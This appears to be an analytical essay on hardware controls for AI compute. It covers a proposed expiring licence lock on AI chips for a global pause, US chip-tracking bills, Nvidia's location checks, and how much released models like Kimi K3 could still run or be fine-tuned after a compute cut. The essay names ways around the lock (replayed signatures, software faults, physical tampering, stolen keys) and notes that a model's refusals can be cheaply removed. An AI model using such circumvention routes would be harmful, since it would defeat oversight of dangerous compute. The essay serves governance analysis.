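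A simplified example shows why a slower connection would slow training. A model with 100 billion weights, at two bytes per weight, produces 200 gigabytes of updates at each step. Sending them takes 2 seconds at 100 gigabytes a second, but 200 seconds at 1 gigabyte a second. If the calculations for each step take 10 seconds, the slower connection increases the total from 12 seconds to 210, so training takes more than 17 times as long. Developers can reduce the delay by exchanging updates less often, and research into doing this would gradually weaken the limit.

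### One week of Buterin's licence

A licence that expires is the strongest of these mechanisms because the chip stops working unless somebody renews it. In *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers proposed a security module on each AI chip that could check for a valid licence and up-to-date software. They pointed out that phones and other devices already contain much of the necessary technology, though it would need to be more secure to withstand a determined government. RAND's researchers considered a similar licence that allows a set amount of use and can be delivered to a machine with no internet connection.

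CNAS and RAND were mainly interested in export controls, so their licences could treat one owner differently from another. Buterin wants the same permission to work for everyone. He describes his scheme in only a few sentences, and engineers would have to settle the details. One cycle might go like this:

1. In the factory, the manufacturer stores three public keys in the security chip, one for each international body. Public keys can't create signatures, so a thief gains nothing by reading them. The security chip also stores the number of the last week it approved and contains a clock that the owner can't reset.
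2. Shortly before week 412 begins, each body decides whether to sign a message that says "week 412".
3. The data centre downloads the three signatures and passes them to every security chip.
4. The security chip checks each signature with the matching public key. It also checks that its clock agrees that week 412 is beginning, which prevents the owner from reusing an old message.
5. If everything matches, the security chip stores the number 412 and lets the AI processor run for another seven days.
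6. If a signature is missing when the seven days end, the security chip withholds something that the processor needs, such as the key that unlocks its basic software. A sensible design would first allow time to save work. Enough of the machine would stay on to receive signatures later and start up again.

Buterin's plan to treat all owners equally depends on a clock that keeps time for years, even without outside power, and that owners can't interfere with. If the security chip had no clock and accepted any message with a higher week number than the last one, an owner could leave a chip switched off for a year and save the 52 sets of signatures published in that time. When a pause began, the owner could use them one after another to run the chip for another year. CNAS or RAND could avoid this by issuing a separate licence for each chip, but Buterin can't, because separate licences would let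 the three bodies favour some owners over others.

Anyone can download the same signatures, so smuggled chips would keep running in ordinary weeks and the scheme would do nothing to enforce export controls. During a pause, however, a smuggled chip would stop along with all the others, unless someone had removed its lock.

### Breaking the lock or abusing it

Owners keep AI chips in their own buildings for years, which gives them plenty of time to look for weaknesses. A software fault could defeat the lock on every chip of the same type, and whoever found it could share the method. The manufacturer could fix the fault with an update, but an owner who wanted to escape the lock wouldn't install it. The security chip would therefore have to require recent software before approving another week of use, which would give the manufacturer some control over whose chips could keep running.

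Physical attacks spread less easily if someone has to open and alter each chip, but they could still be worthwhile. *The Chip Security Act* cites an estimate that smugglers moved 140,000 chips, worth $5 billion to $7 billion, to China in 2024. That is roughly $36,000 to $50,000 per chip, so if removing a lock cost $5,000, it would add 10% to 14% to the price. An enclosure that erases the chip's secrets when opened would raise the cost, but designers would have to make sure that ordinary repairs didn't trigger it.

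Someone could also keep chips running through a pause by stealing the signing keys, but Buterin's proposal requires all three signatures, so they would have to steal keys from three separate bodies. The same requirement means that anyone who could bribe, threaten or disable just one of those bodies could stop the world's industrial AI. A body might also threaten to withhold its signature, for example to demand concessions from a country whose hospitals depended on the chips.

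Requiring two signatures out of three would change the balance. Suppose each body has an independent 1% chance every year of wrongly failing to sign. If all three must sign, the chance of an accidental shutdown in a given year is:

1 − 0.99^3 ≈ 3%

If two of the three keys are enough, at least two bodies have to fail, and the chance of that is only about 0.03%. But a thief would then need only two keys, and one body alone couldn't stop the chips if it saw a real danger. Buterin chose the version that makes stopping easy, which is sensible if the main danger is a runaway AI, but governments would have to accept the risk that a foreign official could shut down their economy's computers for a week.

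Governments might accept the lock more readily if they could check that it did nothing else. In July 2025, according to *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025), China's cyber regulator questioned Nvidia about "serious security issues" and cited American experts who had supposedly revealed tracking and remote shutdown functions in its chips. Nvidia says it wants "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." The suspicion alone makes it hard to persuade China to accept an American lock. Chinese inspectors would want to study the design and take apart finished chips, and American inspectors would want to do the same in China.

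### How long until most chips have the lock?

Even a perfect lock would be almost useless at first, because the chips already in data centres would not have it. Coverage would grow only as owners installed new chips with the lock.

Suppose that from today every new AI chip carries the lock, that all older chips keep working, and that the world's total compute doubles every *d* months. After *t* months the total has grown by a factor of 2^(t/d), while the amount of unlocked compute hasn't changed. The unlocked share is therefore:

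2^(−t/d)

After one doubling, half of all compute is unlocked, and after two, a quarter is. Buterin wants to be able to cut compute by 90 to 99%. For a 90% cut, the unlocked share has to fall to one tenth, which takes 3.3 doublings. A 99% cut takes 6.6 doublings.

Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that the world's AI compute was doubling about every seven months. Its earlier estimate for Nvidia's chips alone was about ten. The date depends heavily on this figure:

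| Compute doubles every | 90% cut possible after | 99% cut possible after |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 23 months | 47 months |
| 10 months | 33 months | 66 months |
| 20 months | 66 months | 133 months |

These periods begin only when every new chip has the lock. If manufacturers started in January 2027 and took two years to design and introduce it, the fastest of the three rates would allow a 90% cut around the end of 2030 and a 99% cut in late 2032. Plan A places superintelligence in 2030 if nobody intervenes, so on that timeline the lock would probably come too late.

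Sanders's moratorium on data centres and Buterin's switch would partly work against each other, because slower growth in compute would delay the point at which the switch becomes useful. If the moratorium lengthened the doubling time from ten months to twenty, a 90% cut would take five and a half years to become possible instead of less than three, although there would also be less compute to worry about.

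Owners will scrap some old chips, and if half of them were gone, each target would arrive one doubling sooner. People who expected a pause might instead keep old chips running, or buy as many as possible before the rule began.

Governments could shorten the wait by ordering owners to switch off the unlocked chips in large data centres. If Kokotajlo is right that these centres hold about 99% of the compute that matters for AI, a good register and a legal order could enforce most of a slowdown before locked chips became common. But governments could then exempt their own armies, as Buterin fears.

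### The Chip Security Act

In 2025, U.S. Representative Foster was preparing a bill directing regulators to write rules on tracking chips and preventing unlicensed ones from starting up, Reuters reported. On May 15 that year, he and seven other House members introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require AI chip makers to include technology that verifies the chips' location, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025).

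One clause states that the bill must not be read as requiring a mechanism that hinders how a chip works, such as "a kill switch or geofencing mechanism" (geofencing would disable a chip outside an approved area). The bill's supporters write that it forbids kill switches, but the clause they quote only says that the bill does not require one. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, describes a draft that also prohibited features that could disable a chip without due process. That draft left out consumer hardware, as Buterin would, and postponed decisions about slowing chips down until after a feasibility study.

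The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026 that would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require some security mechanism for every covered chip that a company exports or transfers within a foreign country. The mechanism could be signal timing, but it could also be "periodic on-site audits or inventories". Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that owners who know when inspectors are coming can move things beforehand. Rehman has no legal training and admits to not having researched the bill deeply, but the objection is a good one. Random visits would be much harder to prepare for.

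By July, Senate leaders planned to attach the Chip Security Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act to the annual defence bill, according to *Tech* (2026), an article posted by Senator Jim Banks's office. The AI Overwatch Act would temporarily ban sales of the most advanced chips to China, and the MATCH Act would press American allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment. On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott endorsed the chip measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which cites Politico. House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the three bills, and only Scott's approval was still needed, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*.

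House Republicans then published the text of the defence bill, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), dated December 8. РИА Новости's *В США ужесточат ограничения на экспорт чипов в Китай* (2026) reports that the bill would cap shipments of certain chips to China and Macau at half the number shipped for use in the United States. The Commerce Department would also have to refuse licences for the most advanced chips to companies based or registered in countries including China, Russia and Iran. The report describes no tracking rule. Congress has not yet passed the bill, so none of these requirements is law.

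If the March version became law, Commerce could learn more about chips abroad but would gain no way to stop a chip. The rule also wouldn't apply to chips that stay in the United States, including those of the American laboratories that a slowdown would most need to restrain.

### Nvidia's location checks

The chip industry has publicly doubted that tracking would work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster told MIT Technology Review, in an interview published on November 12, that Nvidia's representatives had privately reacted in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this", though they never put anything in writing. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) adds that Nvidia did not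 respond when asked to confirm this.

Foster sponsors the bill, so he has a reason to present it as practical. But his account is believable because, according to the bill's supporters, Nvidia had already called software-based location checks "technically feasible to develop". The disagreement may be partly about scale, since a method that works on a test machine in one data centre can still give many false alarms across thousands of networks. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) notes that the toughest option in the bill would have a chip signal its location when it comes online. Nvidia could find that easy to build and still not want legal responsibility for the results.

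On November 30 Nvidia announced an expansion of its export-control programme that will require "neoclouds" (newer companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its tool Fleet Intelligence. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reports that the tool will verify the identity and location of Nvidia products for audits by the Commerce Department. It uses server data and signal delay and covers more than 100,000 chips, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). That is fewer than the estimated number smuggled to China in 2024 alone. Nvidia hasn't said when the requirement will start, according to Voltgrid News.

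*Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the tool is free, so cost shouldn't keep honest companies from using it. Nvidia also has some power over less willing companies, because a neocloud that won't install the software might not be able to buy more chips. That threat would do little to deter a front company created to buy one shipment and disappear. If its chips never report, Nvidia may notice that they are missing, but the tool can't bring them back or stop them from running.

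Location checks also miss customers who use chips remotely. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records Scott's statement on December 3 that Chinese developers were reportedly using the internet to access advanced American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Those chips could pass every location check. The Commerce Department announced a rule on remote access on November 16, but data centres will have to identify their customers to comply, and signal timing can't help them do that.

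At that hearing Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, changed his account of smuggling. In May 2025, according to *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026), he had said "There's no evidence of any AI chip diversion" and pointed out that one of Nvidia's large systems weighs nearly two tonnes. He now told senators he believed smugglers were moving computers containing Nvidia's chips. He explained that the supply chain is very complicated because Nvidia sells chips to other companies that assemble the computers, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony* (2026).

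In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) says that Nvidia built Fleet Intelligence partly to detect smuggling, but that "no company alone can stop smuggling". He also writes that he believes Nvidia never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought would divert them. Both statements can be true if Nvidia didn't know where its chips went after the first sale, which a register with regular location checks is meant to show.

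A soft pause would need far more than Nvidia and Congress are planning. Every manufacturer would have to put a lock on its new chips, in the United States and abroad, and several governments would have to trust the bodies that sign. Location checks could still be a useful first step. They would give inspectors a better list of where chips are and test whether manufacturers can protect the secret keys that a lock would also need.

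### Smuggled, Chinese and military chips

The coverage calculation assumed that every new chip has the lock. If a fraction *p* of new compute comes from chips without it, the unlocked share after *t* months is:

2^(−t/d) + p × (1 − 2^(−t/d))

Over time, the first term shrinks towards zero and the expression approaches *p*. If 5% of new compute has no lock, a 90% cut would take 4.2 doublings (about 30 months at the seven-month rate) instead of 3.3. A 99% cut would never become possible, because it would require governments to keep unlocked chips below 1% of new compute for years.

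Smuggled chips count towards *p* only if someone removes the lock. Chips that have already been smuggled never had one, so they belong to the old stock and will matter less as the total stock grows. But 140,000 smuggled chips would be 1% of a world stock of 14 million similar chips, as much as a 99% cut would leave running. Someone who had gathered them in one place during a pause might own the most powerful AI cluster still in operation.

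Huawei designs China's best-known AI processors, and its chips are a bigger gap because American law can't require the company to add a lock. China's government would have to require it, and would want something in return. The United States could reduce the problem in two ways, but they conflict. It could restrict chipmaking equipment, as the MATCH Act proposes, so that China makes fewer chips of its own, or it could sell China chips with locks, so that Chinese companies need Huawei's less.

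Supporters of the Chip Security Act use a version of the second argument. They warn that broad export bans encourage other countries to invest in Chinese technology, and they think reliable tracking would let the United States sell more to trusted partners. They don't propose selling more to China, and Amodei, who wants to stop such sales, would object strongly to doing so. But a shared pause would be easier to enforce if Chinese data centres used lockable chips instead of chips that nobody can stop. That advantage would disappear if China's engineers could remove the locks, and they would have the money and motive to try.

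Military chips are even harder to control. An army could order chips without the lock, or have the manufacturer disable the lock on ordinary ones. Buterin's random inspections might not catch this, because inspectors who can visit any commercial data centre may never get into a military one. A government might also keep unlocked chips in reserve because it sincerely believed its rival was hiding some.

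Inspectors would have a better chance at the factories. Very few plants can make advanced AI chips, and they are large, expensive and hard to hide. If inspectors counted the chips leaving each plant and tested a random sample for working locks, an army could not easily get a large supply of unlocked chips from these plants. China and the United States would both have to let foreigners count the output of some of their most valuable factories. The inspections would also have to start years before the pause, because locked chips would need time to outnumber the old ones.

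## Would less computing power stop models already released?

Even if governments solved these problems and a pause switched off 99% of the world's industrial AI compute, someone who downloaded Kimi K3 in July would still have it, because storing a file takes no AI chips. Running the model takes chips, but far fewer than Moonshot needed to build it, so the cut would restrict developers building new models much more than people using ones they already have.

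### Training, altering and running a model

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, but its layers divide most of them into 896 groups, which engineers call experts, and send each token to only 16. The model card that Kimi, Moonshot's product brand, publishes with the weights puts the number in use at 104 billion. K3's predecessor learned from 15.5 trillion tokens, according to the Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025). If K3 learned from the same amount (it may well have had more), then at six operations per token for each weight in use its training took:

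6 × 104 billion × 15.5 trillion ≈ 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP

Altering the model takes much less computing power. O'Brien and colleagues used 305 million tokens when they tried to restore dangerous knowledge to their filtered models. Training K3 on that many tokens would take about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP, one fifty-thousandth as much. Running a model takes only about two operations per token for each weight in use, because the software doesn't have to calculate corrections to the weights. K3 could therefore process a million tokens, roughly 750,000 words, with about 2.1 × 10^17 FLOP.

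Here is how long each job would take on 64 H100 chips working at 40% of their peak speed:

| Job | Operations (FLOP) | Time on 64 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Train Kimi K3 from scratch | 9.7 × 10^24 | 12 years |
| Fine-tune it on 305 million tokens | 1.9 × 10^20 | 2 hours |
| Process a million tokens | 2.1 × 10^17 | 8 seconds |

The last figure is optimistic, because chips that run a model spend much of their time fetching weights from memory. A single user would also wait hours for a million tokens of output, since the model writes them one after another, though the cluster could serve many other people in the meantime. Even so, a developer would need about 3,100 H100s running constantly for three months to train K3, while removing its refusals takes a few dozen for an afternoon.

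### How many copies of Kimi K3 could keep running

The main obstacle to running K3 is fitting it into memory. According to Kimi's launch announcement, Moonshot used four-bit weights from an early stage of fine-tuning, so four bits per weight is the model's standard format and doesn't reduce its quality.

2.8 trillion weights × 4 bits ÷ 8 bits per byte = 1.4 terabytes

1.4 terabytes ÷ 80 gigabytes per H100 = 17.5, so at least 18 chips

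Eighteen chips would leave almost no room for the text the model is working on. The number format also stores a scaling factor for every 32 weights, which brings the minimum closer to 19. Moonshot recommends 64 or more chips to serve the model efficiently. Newer chips have more memory, and the model card lists a Dell server with Nvidia's B300 chips as compatible. Eight B300s have over 2 terabytes of memory between them, so one machine can hold the whole model.

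Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which perhaps 12 to 16 million were running. If all 20 million were running and a pause stopped 99% of them, 200,000 would remain:

200,000 ÷ 18 ≈ 11,000 copies of Kimi K3

200,000 ÷ 64 ≈ 3,100 copies at Moonshot's recommended size

The stock of chips has grown since then. Figures in Voronoi's *Ranked* imply that companies shipped about 4.5 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, and quarterly sales grow about 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. If 2026 followed that trend, total sales reached about 42 million by the end of September, and a 99% cut would leave enough for about 23,000 copies.

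These counts are rough because an H100-equivalent measures arithmetic speed, not memory. Chips with more of one often have more of the other. For example, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts one of Google's TPUv7 chips as about 2.3 H100s, and the chip has 2.4 times the memory of an H100. But newer hardware can run agents better than you would expect from its arithmetic speed. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* found that the world's capacity to run agents grew much faster than its compute, which grew 2.6-fold. A regulator who counted only H100-equivalents could therefore leave more agents running than intended.

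Each copy can also serve many users at once. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) estimate that the chips made from 2025 to 2027 could run about 1.9 billion agents at a time with DeepSeek V4 Pro, a fairly cheap open model. One per cent of that is 19 million agents, which could work as many hours as 80 million full-time employees. The real number would be lower because not every chip will run agents, but a criminal group needs very few agents.

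A patient holder of the weights could even run K3 without AI chips. K3 uses 104 billion weights at a time, so a machine must read about 52 gigabytes from memory for each token it writes. A large ordinary server can hold 1.5 terabytes of standard memory and read perhaps 450 gigabytes a second, enough for eight or nine tokens a second. At that speed, a million tokens would take more than a day. This is too slow for a business with customers but might be acceptable to someone looking for a flaw in one bank's software. Buterin's pause would not affect the server, because it contains no AI chip to switch off.

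### A model that fits on one graphics card

A model with 32 billion weights takes up 16 gigabytes at four bits per weight, so it fits on a gaming card with 24 gigabytes of memory and leaves room for the text it is processing. The 200,000 H100s that remain after the cut could each hold at least three models of this size, for a total of at least 600,000.

Copies on people's own machines matter more. Buterin's pause excludes consumer hardware, and Epoch AI's Nvidia figures exclude gaming cards, so a 99% cut in the counted stock might not stop any of these copies. If a million people own a suitable card, which is probably an underestimate, they could run a million copies before and during the pause.

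These small models are improving quickly. Epoch AI found in 2025 that they lagged the frontier by a year or less, much less than the five years Buterin allows for an ability to move from a supercomputer to a laptop. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because a good gaming card is faster than most laptops and small models may do better on tests than on long jobs such as breaking into a network. But if the lag held, models as capable as the best closed ones of December 2026 would run on a gaming card by the end of 2027, halfway through a two-year pause that began now.

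Somebody would have to train those models first, and even small models can take a lot of compute to train. Training a model that uses all 32 billion of its weights for each of 15.5 trillion tokens takes about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, as much as the original Kimi K2. A real pause would make such training rare. Developers could still distil small models from large ones that are already public, which takes less compute, so small models would probably keep improving, but with a longer lag.

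### What a cut would still achieve

Mass attacks on small targets such as water companies would be harder with 99% fewer chips, because far fewer agents could run at once and each would cost more.

Nobody knows how far chip prices would rise. Epoch AI reported in May that renting a chip already cost about 30% more than at the start of the year because supply was tight. Sevilla (2026, *Is a compute crunch coming?*) found that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. In AISI's tests, a long attack on the simulated network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2. If chips became ten times as expensive, the attack would cost $460, which is still cheap for work that takes a human expert about 20 hours. If they became a hundred times as expensive, it would cost $4,600, and attackers would choose their targets more carefully.

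However, higher prices apply to good and bad uses alike. A gang that expects to extort $1 million from a hospital can outbid a school, and probably the hospital's own security staff. Thieves who hijack someone else's machines don't pay for them, although owners would watch their chips more closely if each were worth ten times as much.

The more lasting benefit would be that nobody could download a stronger model next year because nobody would have trained one, but a cut alone would not guarantee this. The 200,000 H100-equivalents left running would match Colossus 1, which according to Epoch AI was the world's largest AI data centre in February 2025. Working together at 40% of their peak, they could train another Kimi K3 in about 34 hours. After a 90% cut, two million would remain, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates that one million could carry out dozens of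 GPT-4-scale training runs at once. Governments would therefore also have to keep the remaining chips scattered or forbid large training runs.

### Can holders improve the model they have?

Scott Alexander was among those who objected in 2016 when OpenAI planned to publish its work. They expected AI to consist of algorithms that could leak, letting anyone with a copy become a leading laboratory. On Astral Codex Ten, he writes that he finds today's world less frightening because people with a copy of a model "can use it but not improve upon it".

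A private person with one gaming card, or a criminal group with 64 rented H100s, can't train a successor to Kimi K3 from scratch, and a pause would make that even harder. But people who already have a model's weights can improve it at particular tasks. OpenAI's researchers raised gpt-oss's biology scores substantially with further training, and a criminal group could try training K3 on records of the group's own successful break-ins. People can also write better software around a model without changing its weights. ARTEX, the tool used in South Korea, is software of this kind, built around language models that its author hadn't trained.

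GLM-5.3 is a stronger counterexample. Z.ai made it by fine-tuning GLM-5.2, which scored 24% on attacks against hardened software, and GLM-5.3 scored 54%. GLM-5.2's weights were public, so another laboratory could in principle have done the same. Few holders of the weights have Z.ai's chips, data and expertise, but some states do. Alexander's remark therefore holds for most holders, but not for the richest, who would also be the most able to keep chips running through a pause.

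A model can also help its holder use chips more efficiently. According to Kimi's announcement, an early version of K3 did most of the team's work on kernels, the small programs that carry out a chip's calculations, late in the model's development. Someone short of chips during a pause could use K3 to write faster kernels for running K3.

### How quickly the effect fades

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) calculated the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a difficult science exam for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question. On average, the cost of a given score fell by 47% a quarter, or about 13-fold a year.

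If the compute needed for a given ability fell equally fast during a pause, the remaining chips would gradually do the work of the missing ones:

Years until a cut is offset = log(size of the cut) ÷ log(yearly fall)

For a 10-fold cut, this gives log 10 ÷ log 13 ≈ 0.9 years, and for a 100-fold cut, 1.8 years. Buterin wants a pause of one to two years, so a 10-fold cut would stop limiting the use of today's abilities before even a one-year pause ended.

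The real effect would probably last longer, because prices can fall without anyone needing less compute. Roodman and Bye found that the price of a new ability falls 75-fold a year at first but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that companies charge extra for a new ability until competitors catch up. Dropping that extra charge lowers the price, but the model still uses just as many chips. The economist Nils Lehr points out in a comment on the article that investors may also be covering some of the cost.

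Cheaper hardware also accounts for part of the fall in AI prices. Roodman and Bye estimate that AI prices fall six times as fast as compute prices, which implies that compute gets about 1.5 times cheaper each year. A pause would block most of that gain by keeping new chips switched off. Without the hardware gain, AI prices would fall about 8.5-fold a year, and the two cuts would last 1.1 and 2.2 years.

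The measured fall in price also depends on the test. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier research in which the yearly fall ranged from about threefold on one mathematics competition to 1,000-fold at some levels of performance. Test scores also leave out the failed attempts and human checking involved in real work, the cost of which may not fall as quickly.

Most importantly, a pause would stop much of the progress that makes AI cheaper. Luna costs less than o3 because OpenAI trained a new model, which took a great many chips. Kimi K3's weights won't shrink over time. People who have them can find faster software to run them, but to get the full 13-fold saving they would need a smaller model that does the same work, and fewer people could train one during a pause.

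Training itself gets cheaper more slowly. By Moonshot's own estimate, K3's design and training methods turn compute into ability about 2.5 times as efficiently as those of K2, released a year earlier. At that rate, a limit on training would last much longer than a limit on use:

| Yearly fall | 10-fold cut offset after | 100-fold cut offset after |
|---|---|---|
| 75-fold (price of a new ability) | 0.5 years | 1.1 years |
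| 13-fold (average price) | 0.9 years | 1.8 years |
| 4.7-fold (price two years later) | 1.5 years | 3.0 years |
| 2.5-fold (Moonshot's training methods) | 2.5 years | 5.0 years |

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains how more efficient training spreads abilities. More people can afford to reach any given level of ability (the access effect), and those who could already afford it can reach a higher level for the same money (the performance effect). The biggest spenders therefore tend to discover dangerous abilities first and have some time to warn others before those abilities spread. A pause would hold back the biggest spenders, but existing abilities would still reach smaller machines, though more slowly.

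### Removing files and checking cloud customers

The remaining options are to make models harder to find, harder to run on other people's machines, or less useful for doing harm.

Taking a model off a download site is the easiest step. The site's operators delete the files and can block new uploads with the same digital fingerprint. But changing a single weight changes the fingerprint, so to catch altered copies the operators would need to test suspicious models or recognise their structure. Other sites may also keep the files. Kimi K3's model card links to both Hugging Face and ModelScope, a Chinese site where an American order would have little force. K3's 1.4 terabytes take about three hours to copy over a fast one-gigabit connection and fit on a disk that costs a few hundred dollars at most.

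Removal would mainly affect law-abiding businesses and individuals who don't yet have the model. Businesses would usually stop looking for it, and many individuals wouldn't bother to search a file-sharing network. Law-abiding hosting companies might also drop the model, although their existing copies would still work. Lv notes that Moonshot released core infrastructure technologies along with the complete weights, so a criminal group or state that already has the files could also have much of the software needed to run them.

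Customer checks at cloud companies can affect people who already have a copy of a model but lack the hardware to run it. The company would confirm who the customer is and who is really paying before renting out a large machine, and it would close the account if complaints about attacks proved justified.

A fairly small number of companies could carry out most of these checks. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, although Meta uses much of its share itself. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the compute sold since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, so American rules alone would cover most of it. Specialised hosts matter too. Fireworks, which runs open models for other companies, processes over 40 trillion tokens a day, about twice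 the volume of OpenAI's developer service at the end of March, according to Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*

Larger models are harder to run unnoticed on rented chips. A new customer who wants 64 chips for Kimi K3 is fairly conspicuous. GLM-5.3 would fit on five H100s at four bits per weight, and thousands of ordinary customers rent a machine with eight. A criminal group could also go through a reseller, as the attacker in South Korea probably did, or steal a legitimate customer's password. Cloud companies would have to make resellers check their own customers and watch for sudden changes in how an account is used.

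The checks would inconvenience law-abiding businesses and cost hosts money. They would most affect criminal groups that rent computing power, but would not affect a private person who runs a small model at home or a state with its own data centres.

Whether a pause would make the checks more effective depends on how governments carried it out. If they chose which data centres stayed open, they could keep only those that checked customers carefully, and the operators would have so many applicants that they could refuse a doubtful one without losing revenue. Buterin's lock, by contrast, would stop all the chips that carry it, including those of the most careful operators. Only chips without a working lock would keep running, and their owners might be the least willing to check customers.

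### Screening DNA orders and repairing software

Someone who uses a model to design a virus still has to make it. Laboratories commonly buy DNA from companies that make it to order, and many large suppliers already screen orders voluntarily. A supplier compares the requested sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins. If part of it matches, staff check who the customer is and whether they have a legitimate use for it. They can refuse the order without knowing whether AI played any part in the design.

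Screening DNA orders works only if enough suppliers do it. A refused customer can try a company that doesn't screen, or split the order among several companies. Some laboratories own machines that make DNA, so the manufacturers of those machines would have to build in similar checks. A model might also help someone redesign a toxin so that it still works but has an unfamiliar sequence. Screening software would then have to predict what a sequence does as well as what it resembles.

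Private people and criminal groups would find these checks hardest to avoid because they rarely have their own means of making DNA, whereas a state can make what it needs in its own laboratories. Legitimate biotechnology companies would face some delays, but hosting companies are not directly involved in DNA orders. Screening does nothing about anthrax grown from a natural sample or ricin taken from castor beans. It is most useful against viruses built from ordered DNA, including the kind of contagious virus that Amodei worries about most.

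Repairing software protects against all five kinds of holder, because none of them can exploit a flaw that no longer exists. In Epoch AI's Firefox test, GLM-5.3 succeeded against six versions of the browser because comparing the code before and after a published fix can reveal where the flaw was. An attacker can then exploit the flaw until the update arrives. Developers can shorten this period by distributing the update as soon as they publish the fix and installing it automatically. At about $1,000 per working attack, even a tenfold rise in the price of compute wouldn't make such flaws safe to leave unfixed.

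Some equipment is too old to update, and a state may know of flaws that nobody else has found. Defenders need computing power to search for such flaws, and a pause that treated every chip alike would take away the machines that security teams use to run models like GLM-5.3. Attacks they had not prevented before the pause would still work. Governments that expect to need a pause would do better to pay for repairs beforehand, while defenders can still use the best models at full scale.
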